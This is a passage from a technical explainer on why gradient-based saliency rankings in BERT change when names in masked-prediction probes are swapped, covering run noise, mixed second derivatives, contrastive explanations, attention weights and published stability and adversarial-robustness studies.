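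Fixing the seed does not reduce the error. In the invented example with 10 copies, about 19% of seeds put the two words in the wrong order. Anyone who chooses one of those seeds will get the wrong order on every run, and the agreement between runs will make it look reliable. Averaging over many inputs can also hide the problem. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations of individual images could change considerably while the average accuracy score over the whole dataset changed little.

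The error is easy to estimate by running the tool with several seeds and reporting how much each word's score varies. This shows which words are clearly in the top five and which are there by chance. Captum can also return the variance of the gradients across copies, and dividing it by the number of copies and taking the square root gives the standard error for each of the 768 numbers. Neither check can detect the upward bias from averaging the gradients over too few copies. Increasing the number of copies and seeing whether the scores keep falling can reveal that bias.

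Fixing the seed also helps when comparing two versions of a sentence. If "Alice" and "Mary" are each a single token, using the same seed adds identical noise at every position in both versions, and part of the error can cancel when the scores are subtracted. If the new name splits into more tokens, the later words shift and receive different noise, so much of this benefit is lost. A single shared seed still gives only one noisy estimate of the effect of changing the name, so a proper comparison repeats the measurement with several seeds.

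## Why does changing a name change the ranking of the other words?

Replacing Alice with Mary will generally change the scores of "than", "lawyer" and "ignorant", even though those words stay in place. This happens even with a plain gradient, which gives the same scores on every run, so the effect comes from the model. BERT mixes information from all positions, so its loss can be more sensitive to "lawyer" in a sentence about Alice than in one about Mary.

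### How a name affects the gradient at another word

Let $x_j$ be the embedding of the name and $x_i$ the embedding of an unchanged word such as "lawyer". The gradient $g_i$ at "lawyer" depends on the whole input, including the name. Its rate of change with respect to the name is a mixed second derivative of the loss:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_j\, \partial x_i}$$

This is a table of 768 × 768 numbers. Each entry gives the rate at which one of the 768 numbers in the gradient at "lawyer" changes as one number in the name's embedding changes. If the new name moves the embedding by $\delta = x_j^{\text{new}} - x_j^{\text{old}}$, then to first order

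$$g_i^{\text{new}} \approx g_i^{\text{old}} + H_{ij}\,\delta$$

and the saliency score, which is the length of the gradient, changes by about

$$\Delta s_i \approx \frac{g_i^{\text{old}} \cdot H_{ij}\,\delta}{\lVert g_i^{\text{old}} \rVert}$$

A name that occurs twice contributes two such terms, so replacing both Alice and Bob in the lawyer sentence takes four.

Changing a name can change the scores of the other words because attention, the other nonlinear steps and the final softmax combine the positions when a language model's loss is computed. If the loss were instead one function of the name plus a separate function of the other words, the mixed derivative would be zero everywhere, and no name could affect another word's score.

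The first-order formula is accurate only for small changes, and swapping a whole word is a large one. In the toy function $f(w, n) = w \tanh(n)$, $w$ stands for the word and $n$ for the name. The gradient with respect to $w$ is $\tanh(n)$, and the mixed derivative at $n = 0$ is 1. If $n$ changes from 0 to 0.1, the formula predicts a gradient of 0.1, and the true value is 0.0997. If $n$ changes from 0 to 2, the formula predicts 2, but the true value is 0.96.

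Real names are far apart in this sense. If the embeddings of two names each have a length of 1.4 and stand at right angles, the distance between them is about 2.0, more than the length of either. The second derivatives near "Alice" may then be a poor guide to the loss near "Mary". An exact formula has to add up the second derivatives along the whole line between the names:

$$g_i^{\text{new}} - g_i^{\text{old}} = \int_0^1 H_{ij}(x + t\delta)\,\delta\; dt$$

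Running the gradient on both sentences gives the difference directly, without computing this integral. But the formula shows that the effect of a name swap depends on the sentence as well as on the two names, so a swap that changes the word ranking in one probe can leave the ranking in another almost unchanged.

Xia, Sedova and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring prompts to elicit memorization in masked language model-based named entity recognition*, found a similar dependence in model outputs, where the advantage of a familiar name varied with the words around it. They tested six masked models that had been further trained to find people's names in text. They put pairs of names into 400 sentences, with one name in each pair taken from that further training and the other not. A version of BERT-base was more confident about the name it had trained on in 72% of pairs with one sentence, but in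 only 63% with another. For a version of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, the range was 59% to 75%. These figures concern confidence that a word is a person's name, so they don't show how much the gradients changed.

Models with smaller second derivatives should have smaller name effects. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) cites earlier work that supports the general idea. In that work, penalising large second derivatives during training made a model's explanations harder to manipulate with small adversarial changes to the input. A name swap is a much larger change, so the benefit might not carry over.

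### How rival words change the ranking

A name can also change the ranking by shifting probability between words that the tool isn't explaining. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the two terms of the gradient formula given earlier combine into a single sum:

$$g_i = \sum_v p(v)\,\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial x_i} = -\sum_{v \neq y} p(v)\, \frac{\partial (z_y - z_v)}{\partial x_i}$$

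Each term in the last sum compares the target with one rival. It measures how a change at position $i$ would move the target's raw score relative to that rival's, weighted by the rival's probability. A gradient for "more" therefore combines many comparisons, such as "more" against "less" and "more" against "quite".

The total probability of the rivals, $1 - p(y)$, affects all positions equally. It can be taken out of the sum:

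$$g_i = -(1 - p(y)) \sum_{v \neq y} q(v)\, \frac{\partial (z_y - z_v)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{1 - p(y)}$$

Here $q(v)$ is the rival's share of the probability that BERT doesn't give to the target. If a new name raises BERT's probability for "more" but leaves these shares and all the contrasts unchanged, every score shrinks by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when the shares change, even if the target's probability does not.

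This invented example uses the lawyer sentence, with "more" as the target and a single number in place of each 768-number contrast. "Than" helps rule out "quite" but fits "less" and "more" equally well. "Lawyer" matters mainly for choosing between "more" and "less".

| Token | "More" against "less" | "More" against "quite" |
|---|---|---|
| lawyer | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| than | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Suppose a change of names leaves these contrasts alone and only moves probability from "less" to "quite":

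| Names | p(more) | p(less) | p(quite) | Score of "lawyer" | Score of "than" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Mary, Tom | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

BERT predicts "more" with the same probability in both sentences, but "lawyer" scores higher with Alice and Bob, and "than" scores higher with Mary and Tom. Both rankings correctly describe the gradient. They differ because the tool mostly explains why BERT predicts "more" rather than "less" in one sentence, and "more" rather than "quite" in the other.

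A word can also get a low score because its contrasts cancel. If a small change to the word would favour the target over one rival and favour another rival over the target by the same amount, the two contrasts have opposite signs. If the two rivals are also equally probable, the word's score is zero, even though the word matters to both comparisons. Changing the name can upset this balance and move the word from the bottom of the list into the top-five set. Complete cancellation across 768 numbers is unlikely, but partial cancellation is probably common.

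There is evidence that irrelevant words can shift BERT's probabilities without changing its choice. In *Sorting through the noise*, Pandia and Ettinger (2021) gave BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 short texts such as "Sebastian lives in France. The capital of Sebastian's country is [MASK]", then added facts that had no bearing on the answer. When the added facts were unrelated, such as that Sebastian drives a car, the models still usually ranked "Paris" above the other capitals, but its probability fell steadily as more were added. A single related addition, such as a second person who lives in Indonesia, had a much larger effect and often made the models rank a wrong capital above "Paris". Pandia and Ettinger added words instead of changing names, so their results support only the general point that probabilities can shift a lot while the model's choice stays the same.

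If the shift is large enough to put another word first, the tool explains that word instead. With only two possible words, this would not affect the ranking, because the contrast between them only changes sign and the norm does not depend on sign. With more possible words, the ranking can change. Suppose a third pair of names gives "less" a probability of 0.45, "more" 0.40 and "quite" 0.15, with the same contrasts as before. The tool now explains "less" and gives "than" a score of 0.19, whereas "than" would have scored 0.39 if the tool had explained "more" in the same sentence. The score of "lawyer" is 0.75 in both cases.

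### Explaining one word against another

The remedy for shifting rivals is to choose the comparison in advance. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, do this by asking why a model predicted a target word instead of one particular alternative, which they call the foil. In their contrastive version of the gradient norm, the score is the length of

$$g_i^{*} = \frac{\partial (z_y - z_f)}{\partial x_i}$$

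where $f$ is the foil. They measure the length by adding up the absolute values of the numbers, whereas the toolkit that Zhou and colleagues used takes the square root of the sum of squares. They also give contrastive versions of two other methods. One multiplies the gradient by the embedding, and the other erases a word and records how the outputs for target and foil change.

The formula needs raw scores because the difference between two raw scores doesn't depend on the probabilities of other words. In the invented example, the contrastive scores for "more" against "less" are 1.5 for "lawyer" and 0.2 for "than" with all three pairs of names. If the formula used probabilities instead, the other rivals would affect the scores again through the softmax.

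The method suits the probes of Zhou and colleagues well, because it would explain the choice between the right word and its opposite. It also works regardless of which of the two words BERT ranks higher, or whether a third word ranks above both. Swapping the target and foil reverses the sign of the gradient without changing its length.

Yin and Neubig illustrate the difference with the text "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary explanations usually give most weight to the word just before the prediction, here "from". When they asked why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", "dog" stood out, but when the alternative was "walking", "stop" stood out.

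They also tested the methods on 12 types of sentence pair in which grammar decides between two words. In "Katherine can't help herself", for example, the name rules out "himself". They scored each method by the average of 1 divided by the rank it gave the deciding word, so a perfect score is 1. On GPT-2, the ordinary gradient norm scored 0.57, below the 0.58 of random numbers, and the contrastive version scored 0.60. With a foil, the score for erasing words rose from 0.61 to 0.65 on GPT-2 and from 0.64 to 0.71 on GPT-Neo, a similar model.

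The gain for the gradient norm is small, and the test assumes that the model relies on the same word as the grammar rule. When GPT-2 gave the wrong word a higher probability, the contrastive methods had no clear advantage. This is a concern for Zhou and colleagues' probes, because BERT probably got about half of them wrong. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo also process text only from left to right, so the measured gains may not carry over to masked models, although the algebra does.

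Fixing the foil doesn't remove the whole name effect. The contrast between "more" and "less" has its own mixed derivative with respect to "lawyer" and the name, so the contrastive score for "lawyer" can also change with the name. Computing both ordinary and contrastive scores with the same two sets of names is therefore useful. If only the ordinary ranking changes, the cause is a shift among the rival predictions. If the contrastive ranking also changes, by more than it varies between runs, the name affects how sensitive the choice between "more" and "less" is to the other words.

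### What a new name does to attention weights

A new name cannot reorder the other words in one special case, a single attention head in BERT's first layer. The masked position's query comes from the mask's embedding and position, and each word's key comes from that word's embedding and position. No information has moved between positions yet, so a new name with the same number of tokens changes only the keys at its own positions.

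For every other word, the top of the attention formula, $\exp(q_m \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})$, therefore stays the same. Only the sum underneath changes, and all words share that sum. If $A$ is the total weight on the names before the swap and $A'$ the total after it, then

$$a'_{m,i} = a_{m,i} \times \frac{1 - A'}{1 - A}$$

for every other word $i$. Suppose the names' total weight rises from 0.10 to 0.28. Each other weight is multiplied by 0.72/0.90 = 0.8, so "than" might fall from 0.20 to 0.16 and "lawyer" from 0.15 to 0.12. Their order stays the same. The top-five set can still change, but only because a name enters or leaves it.

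People rarely look at just one head, and the rule fails when they average several, because each head has its own factor. In this invented example with two heads, the new name halves the other weights in head A and leaves head B unchanged.

| | Head A | Head B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "than", old name | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.200 |
| "lawyer", old name | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.190 |
| "than", new name | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
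| "lawyer", new name | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.165 |

Neither head reorders the two words, but the average does.

From the second layer on, the rule fails even for a single head. The vectors at "lawyer", at "than" and at the mask contain some information about the name, so all the keys and the query can change. The rule can therefore hold only in the first layer, which has 12 of BERT-base's 144 heads.

Names of different lengths break the rule in the first layer too. Suppose a two-token name replaces Alice in "Alice is Bob's lawyer, so Alice is [MASK] ignorant of the law than Bob". The words between the two mentions of the name move one place to the right, and everything after the second mention, including the mask, moves two. This changes the keys of all these words and the query at the mask. Experimenters can avoid this by testing only names that are single tokens in the model under study. Researchers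 also disagree about whether attention weights are explanations at all, which is a separate issue.

### Do language models treat names differently?

The name effect would be small if models processed all names in nearly the same way. Several experiments show that they don't.

Some first names are associated with famous people. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) gave the largest GPT-2 model the words "A new report from CNN says that Donald", and it assigned "Trump" a 99% probability of coming next. Even after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald", the probability was 34%. They also wrote 26 question templates about two people and counted how often swapping the two names changed a model's answer. RoBERTa-base, after training on the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, changed its answer in 15.7% of cases on average, and in 51% for the five most affected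 templates. A larger RoBERTa changed its answer in 9.8% of cases.

The larger RoBERTa changed its answer far less often, in only 2.5% of cases, after training on Winogrande, a set of puzzles about which of two people or things a sentence refers to. Shwartz and colleagues suspect that the many ordinary uses of names in Winogrande weakened the model's association between names and famous people. If so, the size of a name effect depends on a model's training as well as its architecture, and results for RoBERTa are only a rough guide to BERT.

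A model can also use context to work out which thing a name refers to. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, tested whether five left-to-right models separate different things with the same name, such as Georgia the country and Georgia the US state. In Llama-2 7B, their measure of separation rose from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 at layer 8, out of a maximum of 1. The rest of the sentence therefore quickly changes what the vector at the name's position represents. This is another way a name and the words around it interact, although the study tested no masked models.

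Models also split and represent rare names differently from common ones. *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2021) examined 3,757 US first names in BERT and three other models. BERT had a single token for 62% of the names most common among white men, but for only 8% of those most common among Black women. The study also put every name into the same 1,000 sentences from Reddit and measured how similar the name's vectors were from one sentence to the next. In a middle layer of BERT, the average similarity was 0.84 for names split into several tokens and 0.77 for single-token names, so the vectors of single-token names, which tend to be more common, changed more from sentence to sentence.

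The paper's title attributes this to overfitting, meaning that a model fitted a rare name too closely to the few contexts in which it occurred. That interpretation rested partly on a second result, that the vectors of rare names move further from their initial embeddings. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported a bug in the code that produced this second result. After the correction, there was no statistically significant link between a name's frequency and this movement. The erratum greatly weakens the case for overfitting, but it doesn't affect the results on tokens or on similarity between sentences.

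A name's frequency, token count and demographic associations tend to go together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) varied these factors separately in models trained to reason about social situations. They found that a name's demographic associations and its number of tokens each systematically affected the models' behaviour when the other factors were controlled for. Choosing names with the same number of tokens is therefore a sensible precaution, but their demographic associations can still affect the results.

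Names that look alike to people can also be quite different inputs to a model. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) ran almost half a million first names through 12 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens for a model. Of these names, 23,095 were a single token for at least one tokenizer, but only 4,052 were a single token for all 12. The same tokenizer can keep "Emily" as one token and split "Emilee" into two. A list of names that works for one model may therefore have to be checked again for another.

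Nayeem and Rafiei then compared 200 pairs of names that were similar in frequency, length and demographic associations, but in which one name was a single token and the other was split into several. Halfway through the network, they read off the probabilities of adjectives such as "excellent" and "promising" and weighted them by the adjectives' strength. In a prompt about a fellowship, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B favoured the stronger adjectives more for the single-token names. The gaps were much larger in Qwen than in Llama, and a third model, Ministral-3-3B, showed almost none in this setting. Single-token names may also have appeared more often in the training text, so Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that the split itself causes the gaps.

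Across the three models, the fellowship gap had shrunk by the last layer, and the gap in a prompt about hiring had reversed. So the output alone doesn't show the size or direction of a name's effect inside a model.

Current large models are also sensitive to names when the rest of the wording stays the same. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tests whether models notice insults disguised as politeness, using 508 multiple-choice questions about 170 scenes. Two further versions renamed every character but kept the dialogue, ranks and relationships the same. Even with the temperature set to zero, which largely removes randomness from a model's answers, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points on average in four models, with the largest fall in Qwen3.8-Max. A fifth model, trained specifically for the task, kept its accuracy. The old names may have helped the other four recall the source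 text. If so, part of the fall would come from poorer recall instead of weaker reasoning.

None of these experiments computed saliency scores, but their results make it unsafe to assume that a model performs the same computation for every name. Calling a changed ranking an error relies on that assumption.

### When is a changed ranking a fault?

Crabbé and van der Schaar give a precise criterion. Suppose a change $r$ to the input, such as shifting an image by one pixel, never affects the output of a model $f$:

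$$f(r(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

A model is invariant to a change in its input if its prediction stays the same, and a faithful explanation should respect this. Some explanations should stay exactly the same too, which is called explanation invariance. A saliency map should instead move with the input, which is called equivariance. For example, if the image shifts by one pixel, the map should too. A method's score is the average similarity between its actual explanations and the ones that invariance or equivariance requires, taken over all the changes in question. A perfect score is 1.

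Under this criterion, if BERT treated Alice and Mary alike, exchanging them should leave the scores of "lawyer" and "than" unchanged, and Mary should receive the score that Alice had in the same role. The criterion also requires every change to be reversible, as exchanging Alice and Mary is. This rules out replacing every name with Alice, because nobody could tell afterwards who was who.

If the output is the same for both names at every possible value of the other words' embeddings, then by definition its plain gradient with respect to those embeddings is the same too. Equal outputs for two actual sentences don't guarantee equal gradients.

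As a toy example, suppose the output is $w$ with one name and $w + 0.01\sin(100w)$ with another. The two outputs never differ by more than 0.01, and at $w = 0$ they are identical. But the slope there is 1 with the first name and 2 with the second, so the word's score doubles even though the prediction stays the same. SmoothGrad would help here, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 covers several of these ripples, and averaging over enough noisy copies brings the second slope back to about 1. It wouldn't remove a name effect that extends over a wider region than the noise.

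Crabbé and van der Schaar observed the same thing in real networks. They trained image classifiers with a strong built-in tendency to ignore rotations and reflections. The predictions stayed almost invariant during training, but the gradients soon stopped rotating and reflecting with the images. They warn against assuming that a nearly invariant model will have nearly invariant explanations. Their only test on text used a simple network that ignores word order, and they shuffled the words instead of changing names. It is therefore unclear how strongly this applies to BERT.

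If the model uses the name, a changed ranking may be correct. Suppose BERT relies on "lawyer" when the client is called Bob, but reacts mainly to the name when he is called Donald. A tool that returned the same ranking for both sentences would be wrong about at least one of them. BERT would be at fault for reacting to a name that shouldn't matter to the logic of the sentence. For the same reason, Crabbé and van der Schaar advise making explanations invariant only when the model is.

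The full probabilities are therefore worth comparing before blaming the saliency tool. If they differ clearly between two sets of names, the model is using the names in some way, and a change in the ranking is to be expected. If they are almost identical, a changed ranking may come from noise between runs or from local slopes that hardly affect the output. The 1,343 steady answers that Zhou and colleagues found are not enough to tell which case applies without the full probabilities.

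## How large is the change in controlled tests?

When researchers replace a few words without trying to change the explanation, the new importance scores usually still resemble the old ones. In tests on transformers, most correlations between the old and new scores lie between 0.5 and 0.8, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. With correlations in this range, about two of the five highest-scoring words can change. These tests give only a rough idea of the effect of changing names, because none of them changed only the names in a masked prediction.

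### Measuring agreement between two rankings

The simplest measure is the number of words that two top-five sets share. Random sets share some words too. With $n$ candidate words, each word in the first set has a probability of $5/n$ of being in the second, so the expected number of shared words is

$$5 \times \frac{5}{n} = \frac{25}{n}$$

Two random sets of five words drawn from 15 candidates share 25/15, or about 1.7, words on average, and 17% of such pairs share three or more. An overlap of three out of five in a single sentence is therefore weak evidence of a stable explanation. For the 20 tokens of the lawyer sentence, the average overlap by chance is 1.25 words.

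Some studies instead report the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both sets. Two five-word sets that share three words have an index of 3/7, or 0.43, and two that share four have an index of 4/6, or 0.67.

Rank correlation uses the whole ranking. If there are no ties, Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

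where $d_i$ is the difference between a word's two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for unrelated ones.

Top-five overlap and rank correlation can give different results for the same change. Among 20 tokens, if "law" and "Bob" swap fifth and sixth place and the others keep their ranks, the rank correlation is 0.998, although one word in the top five has changed. If the top five tokens keep their order and the other 15 reverse theirs, the top five are identical but the rank correlation is 0.16.

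If the two sets of scores behave roughly like correlated normal variables, a rank correlation of 0.8 across 20 tokens corresponds to about 3.4 shared words in the top five, and a correlation of 0.6 corresponds to about 2.7.

Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves instead of the ranks, so one or two words with very high scores can dominate it.

### Replacing nouns in three language models

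Ding and Koehn, who also included SmoothGrad, ran the test closest to a name swap. They compared sentence openings that differ only in nouns that shouldn't affect the prediction. In one pair, "nun" and "son" become "woman" and "boy", and the model should still predict "she".

Ding and Koehn took the openings from two template-based sets. Syneval tests whether a model predicts a singular or plural verb next, and Winobias tests whether it predicts a masculine or feminine pronoun. They used 24 templates from Syneval and 254 from Winobias, and compared the first example of each template with the others. They tested two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a QRNN, and a 16-layer transformer with 247 million parameters. Unlike BERT, all three predict the next word from the text to its left. SmoothGrad averaged over 30 noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients used 100 steps.

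Ding and Koehn also replaced each model's output layer with one that chooses between two tags, such as singular and plural. Because the target then has only one alternative, a new noun can't change the ranking by shifting probability among alternatives.

The table gives the average Pearson correlation between the scores before and after the replacement, for explanations of the expected tag. For pronouns, the expected tag is always the feminine one.

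| Model | Method | Verb number (Syneval) | Pronoun gender (Winobias) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Plain gradient | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Transformer | SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Transformer | Integrated gradients | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| LSTM | Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| LSTM | SmoothGrad | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| QRNN | Plain gradient | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| QRNN | SmoothGrad | 0.17 | 0.18 |
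| QRNN | Integrated gradients | 0.45 | 0.50 |

SmoothGrad was the most consistent method for the transformer and the least consistent for the QRNN, so averaging over noise does not make explanations more consistent in every network. Plain gradients and integrated gradients involve no random draws, so all of their disagreement comes from the new nouns. SmoothGrad's correlations also reflect random variation between runs. Ding and Koehn don't report how well two runs on the same sentence agreed, so SmoothGrad's correlations of 0.60 and 0.78 might have been higher if it had averaged over more noisy copies.

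The correlations cover every word in the opening, including the replaced nouns, but the name effect concerns only the other words. Ding and Koehn also multiplied each gradient by the embedding, while the toolkit that Zhou and colleagues used takes the gradient's norm, and this difference affects stability a lot.

In a second test, Ding and Koehn kept the sentences the same and changed the model. They trained a four-layer transformer to imitate the 16-layer one and compared the explanations of the two. SmoothGrad's correlation was 0.60 on Syneval and 0.66 on Winobias, compared with 0.22 and 0.10 for the plain gradient. On Syneval, SmoothGrad's explanations agreed as well between the two networks as they did between two wordings in the same network. A low correlation in this test doesn't necessarily mean the explanation method is unreliable, because the smaller model may reach its answers differently.

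They also checked whether the explanations were plausible. An explanation passed if the noun that matched the predicted tag scored higher than the noun that pointed to the other tag. For the transformer, SmoothGrad passed in 90% of cases on Syneval and 99% on Winobias. For the QRNN on Winobias, the more stable method was less plausible. The plain gradient had a correlation of 0.57 but passed in only 24% of cases, while SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.18 and passed in 79%.

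When Ding and Koehn used the norm instead, SmoothGrad's pass rate for the transformer on Winobias fell from 99% to 44%. They point out that the norm suits this test poorly because it can't be negative and so can't show that a noun counts against a tag.

### Replacements chosen to do damage

Other studies search for the replacements that change an explanation most while the predicted label stays the same. Their results describe a worst case, and can look alarming just because many replacements were tried. Suppose random replacements give normally distributed correlations between the original and new explanations, with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.10. An attacker who tries 50 replacements and keeps the worst will get a correlation of about 0.58 on average, even if nothing is special about that replacement. A single random change, such as Alice to Mary, will give 0.80 on average.

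In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) took 500 sentences from film reviews and replaced words with near-synonyms, starting with the words that mattered most to the prediction. They tried up to 50 synonyms for each word and kept only versions with the same predicted label. From these they picked either the version whose explanation had changed most or a random one. The table shows the average rank correlations for both choices, using integrated gradients on RoBERTa and on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT.

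| Words changed | DistilBERT, searched | DistilBERT, random | RoBERTa, searched | RoBERTa, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 20% to 30% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 40% to 50% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The random columns are the better guide to a name swap. Replacing both names in the lawyer sentence changes 4 of its 20 tokens, or 20%, at the lower end of the middle row. That row may overstate the effect, because even the random versions replaced the most important words first. But Sinha and colleagues counted negative correlations as zero, which raises the average correlations and makes the effect look smaller.

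For DistilBERT with under 10% of words changed, the top halves of the two rankings overlapped by 77% with the search and 81% without it. These overlaps are less impressive than they sound, because two random halves would overlap by 50% on average.

A model's confidence can change even when its predicted label doesn't. In one example from Sinha and colleagues, changing "a sometimes tedious film" to "a occasionally exasperating flick" leaves the label negative but lowers the model's confidence from 0.98 to 0.57. A model that has become this unsure may well be relying on different words, so a changed ranking could be correct. Robust predictions also don't guarantee stable explanations. Sinha and colleagues tested a BERT model with extra training to resist attacks on its predictions. With under 10% of words changed, its correlations were 0.53 with the search and 0.73 without, lower than those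 of the other two models.

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) set a stricter limit in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*. They replaced at most four words per text and allowed BERT's probability for its answer to change by at most 0.1. For 200 texts from each of three datasets, they searched for the synonyms that changed the ranking most within these limits. The table shows the average rank correlations.

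| Method | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Blanking out one word at a time | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times embedding | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| LIME | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Random scores | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.39 |

The last row, for random scores, shows how far a search can lower the numbers. Random scores are unrelated to the text, so their correlation would average about 0 without a search. LIME's scores vary randomly between runs, and the search can lower its numbers too by keeping the draws that happen to give the lowest values. LIME's 0.00 on Yelp reviews, which average about 120 tokens, therefore doesn't show that it reacts strongly to synonyms.

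The gradient norm is far more stable than the gradient times the embedding, though both start from the same gradients. The values for the product, 0.34 to 0.56, are close to the 0.37 and 0.55 that Ding and Koehn found in their transformer for the plain gradient, which they also multiplied by the embedding. Their figures therefore probably understate how stable a tool based on the norm would be. Yin and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad, so this is a guess for the tool that Zhou and colleagues used. Even a rank correlation of 0.80 allows one or two changes in a top-five set.

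The replacements are also often poor synonyms. In one film review, "a film well worth seeing" became "a films well worth staring", and in a news story General Motors became "comprehensive motors". A name swap normally leaves a grammatical sentence, so it should disturb the model less than replacements like these.

*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) tests an attack that replaces up to 40% of the words in texts from five datasets. For every model and explanation method, the attack lowered the correlation between the original and new explanations much more than a baseline that picked both the words and the synonyms at random. In one news story, the changes included a name swap, "Rumsfeld" to "Clinton", as well as "location" to "places" and "Romania" to "Rumania". The classifier's confidence that this was world news fell only from 0.99 to 0.97,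 but the correlation between the two explanations was −0.07. Since several words changed at once, the example doesn't show how much the surname contributed. Ivankay and colleagues also chose it to illustrate fragility.

They also attacked each of BERT's 144 attention heads separately and found that weights usually changed more in later layers than in earlier ones, where less information from the replaced words has spread to other positions.

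Ivankay and colleagues also found that replacements chosen for one model and explanation method lowered the correlations for other models and methods more than random replacements did, in some cases by about 0.4 more when roughly 10% of the words had changed. A ready-made list of replacements, such as "cinematographic" for "movie", worked without any access to the model. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) describes a later attack that changed explanations even more while producing more fluent text, so the earlier attacks had not found the largest possible changes.

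### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies of word-importance scores find similar instability. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) tests one of the smallest possible changes to a prompt, adding a single token to the end. It reports an average Jaccard index over ten prompts of 0.62 for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.44 for Claude 2.1, all already old models at the time. For two sets of five words, an index of 0.44 would mean about three shared words.

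Paraphrasing changes more of the wording than changing a name does. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.69 and a top-five overlap of 86% for its own method, RISE, when the prompt is paraphrased. The overlap depends heavily on how many units a prompt has, because chance alone gives 33% with 15 units and 63% with eight.

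*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) tests masked models with a classification layer on original and paraphrased reviews. Its stability score fell after paraphrasing in all 12 combinations of model, dataset and data split. For BERT, it fell by 10% to 14%.

Much of the recent work on stability concerns circuits rather than words. A circuit is a small part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. To find one, researchers score the connections between components, often with gradients, and keep those with the highest scores. As with a top-five set, small changes in scores near the cut-off can change which connections they keep.

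One standard test uses prompts with names, such as "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated exact importance scores, rather than gradient approximations, for every connection in GPT-2 small on such prompts. The scores still varied a lot between prompts. Noise in the method can't explain this, so a connection's importance does depend on the prompt. They also found that gradient approximations added further error and that choosing a circuit from the scores amplified the differences. The prompts differ in more than their names, so the result doesn't measure the effect of changing names alone.

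Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, drew several samples of prompts from the same template and compared the resulting circuits. When they added up the gradients more accurately, the circuits overlapped as much as before or more, so some of the earlier variation came from the method.

Wu and colleagues then compared templates using 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different phrasings of the same task. A name swap keeps the phrasing, so it should have a smaller effect, but a test of names needs the same comparison within and between groups.

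Some evidence suggests that models have components tied to individual names. In prompts like the one about Mary and Tom, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) identifies internal features that respond to particular names, such as Jane or Tom. In prompts with that name, switching off one such feature reduced the model's preference for the right answer by an average of 0.89, compared with a full preference of 3.73, measured in raw scores before the softmax. Replacing other content words changed the effects of the main attention heads very little.

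*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) finds a similar pattern for entities more generally. It maps how internal features influence a prediction. The maps for different entities share features mainly in the early layers, and the features in the late layers are specific to each entity.

None of these studies measures how the explanation of a masked prediction changes when only the names in the sentence change. Their results make a name effect likely, but don't show how large it is in BERT compared with the variation between runs.

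### Separating the name effect from run noise

One way to separate the two is to run the tool ten times for each of five pairs of names, which makes 50 runs per sentence. Each run uses new random noise, but the target word, noise level and number of copies stay the same, and every name is a single token.

Now look at the score of one word, such as "lawyer". Its score in run $k$ with name pair $j$ is

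$$s_{jk} = m + n_j + r_{jk}$$

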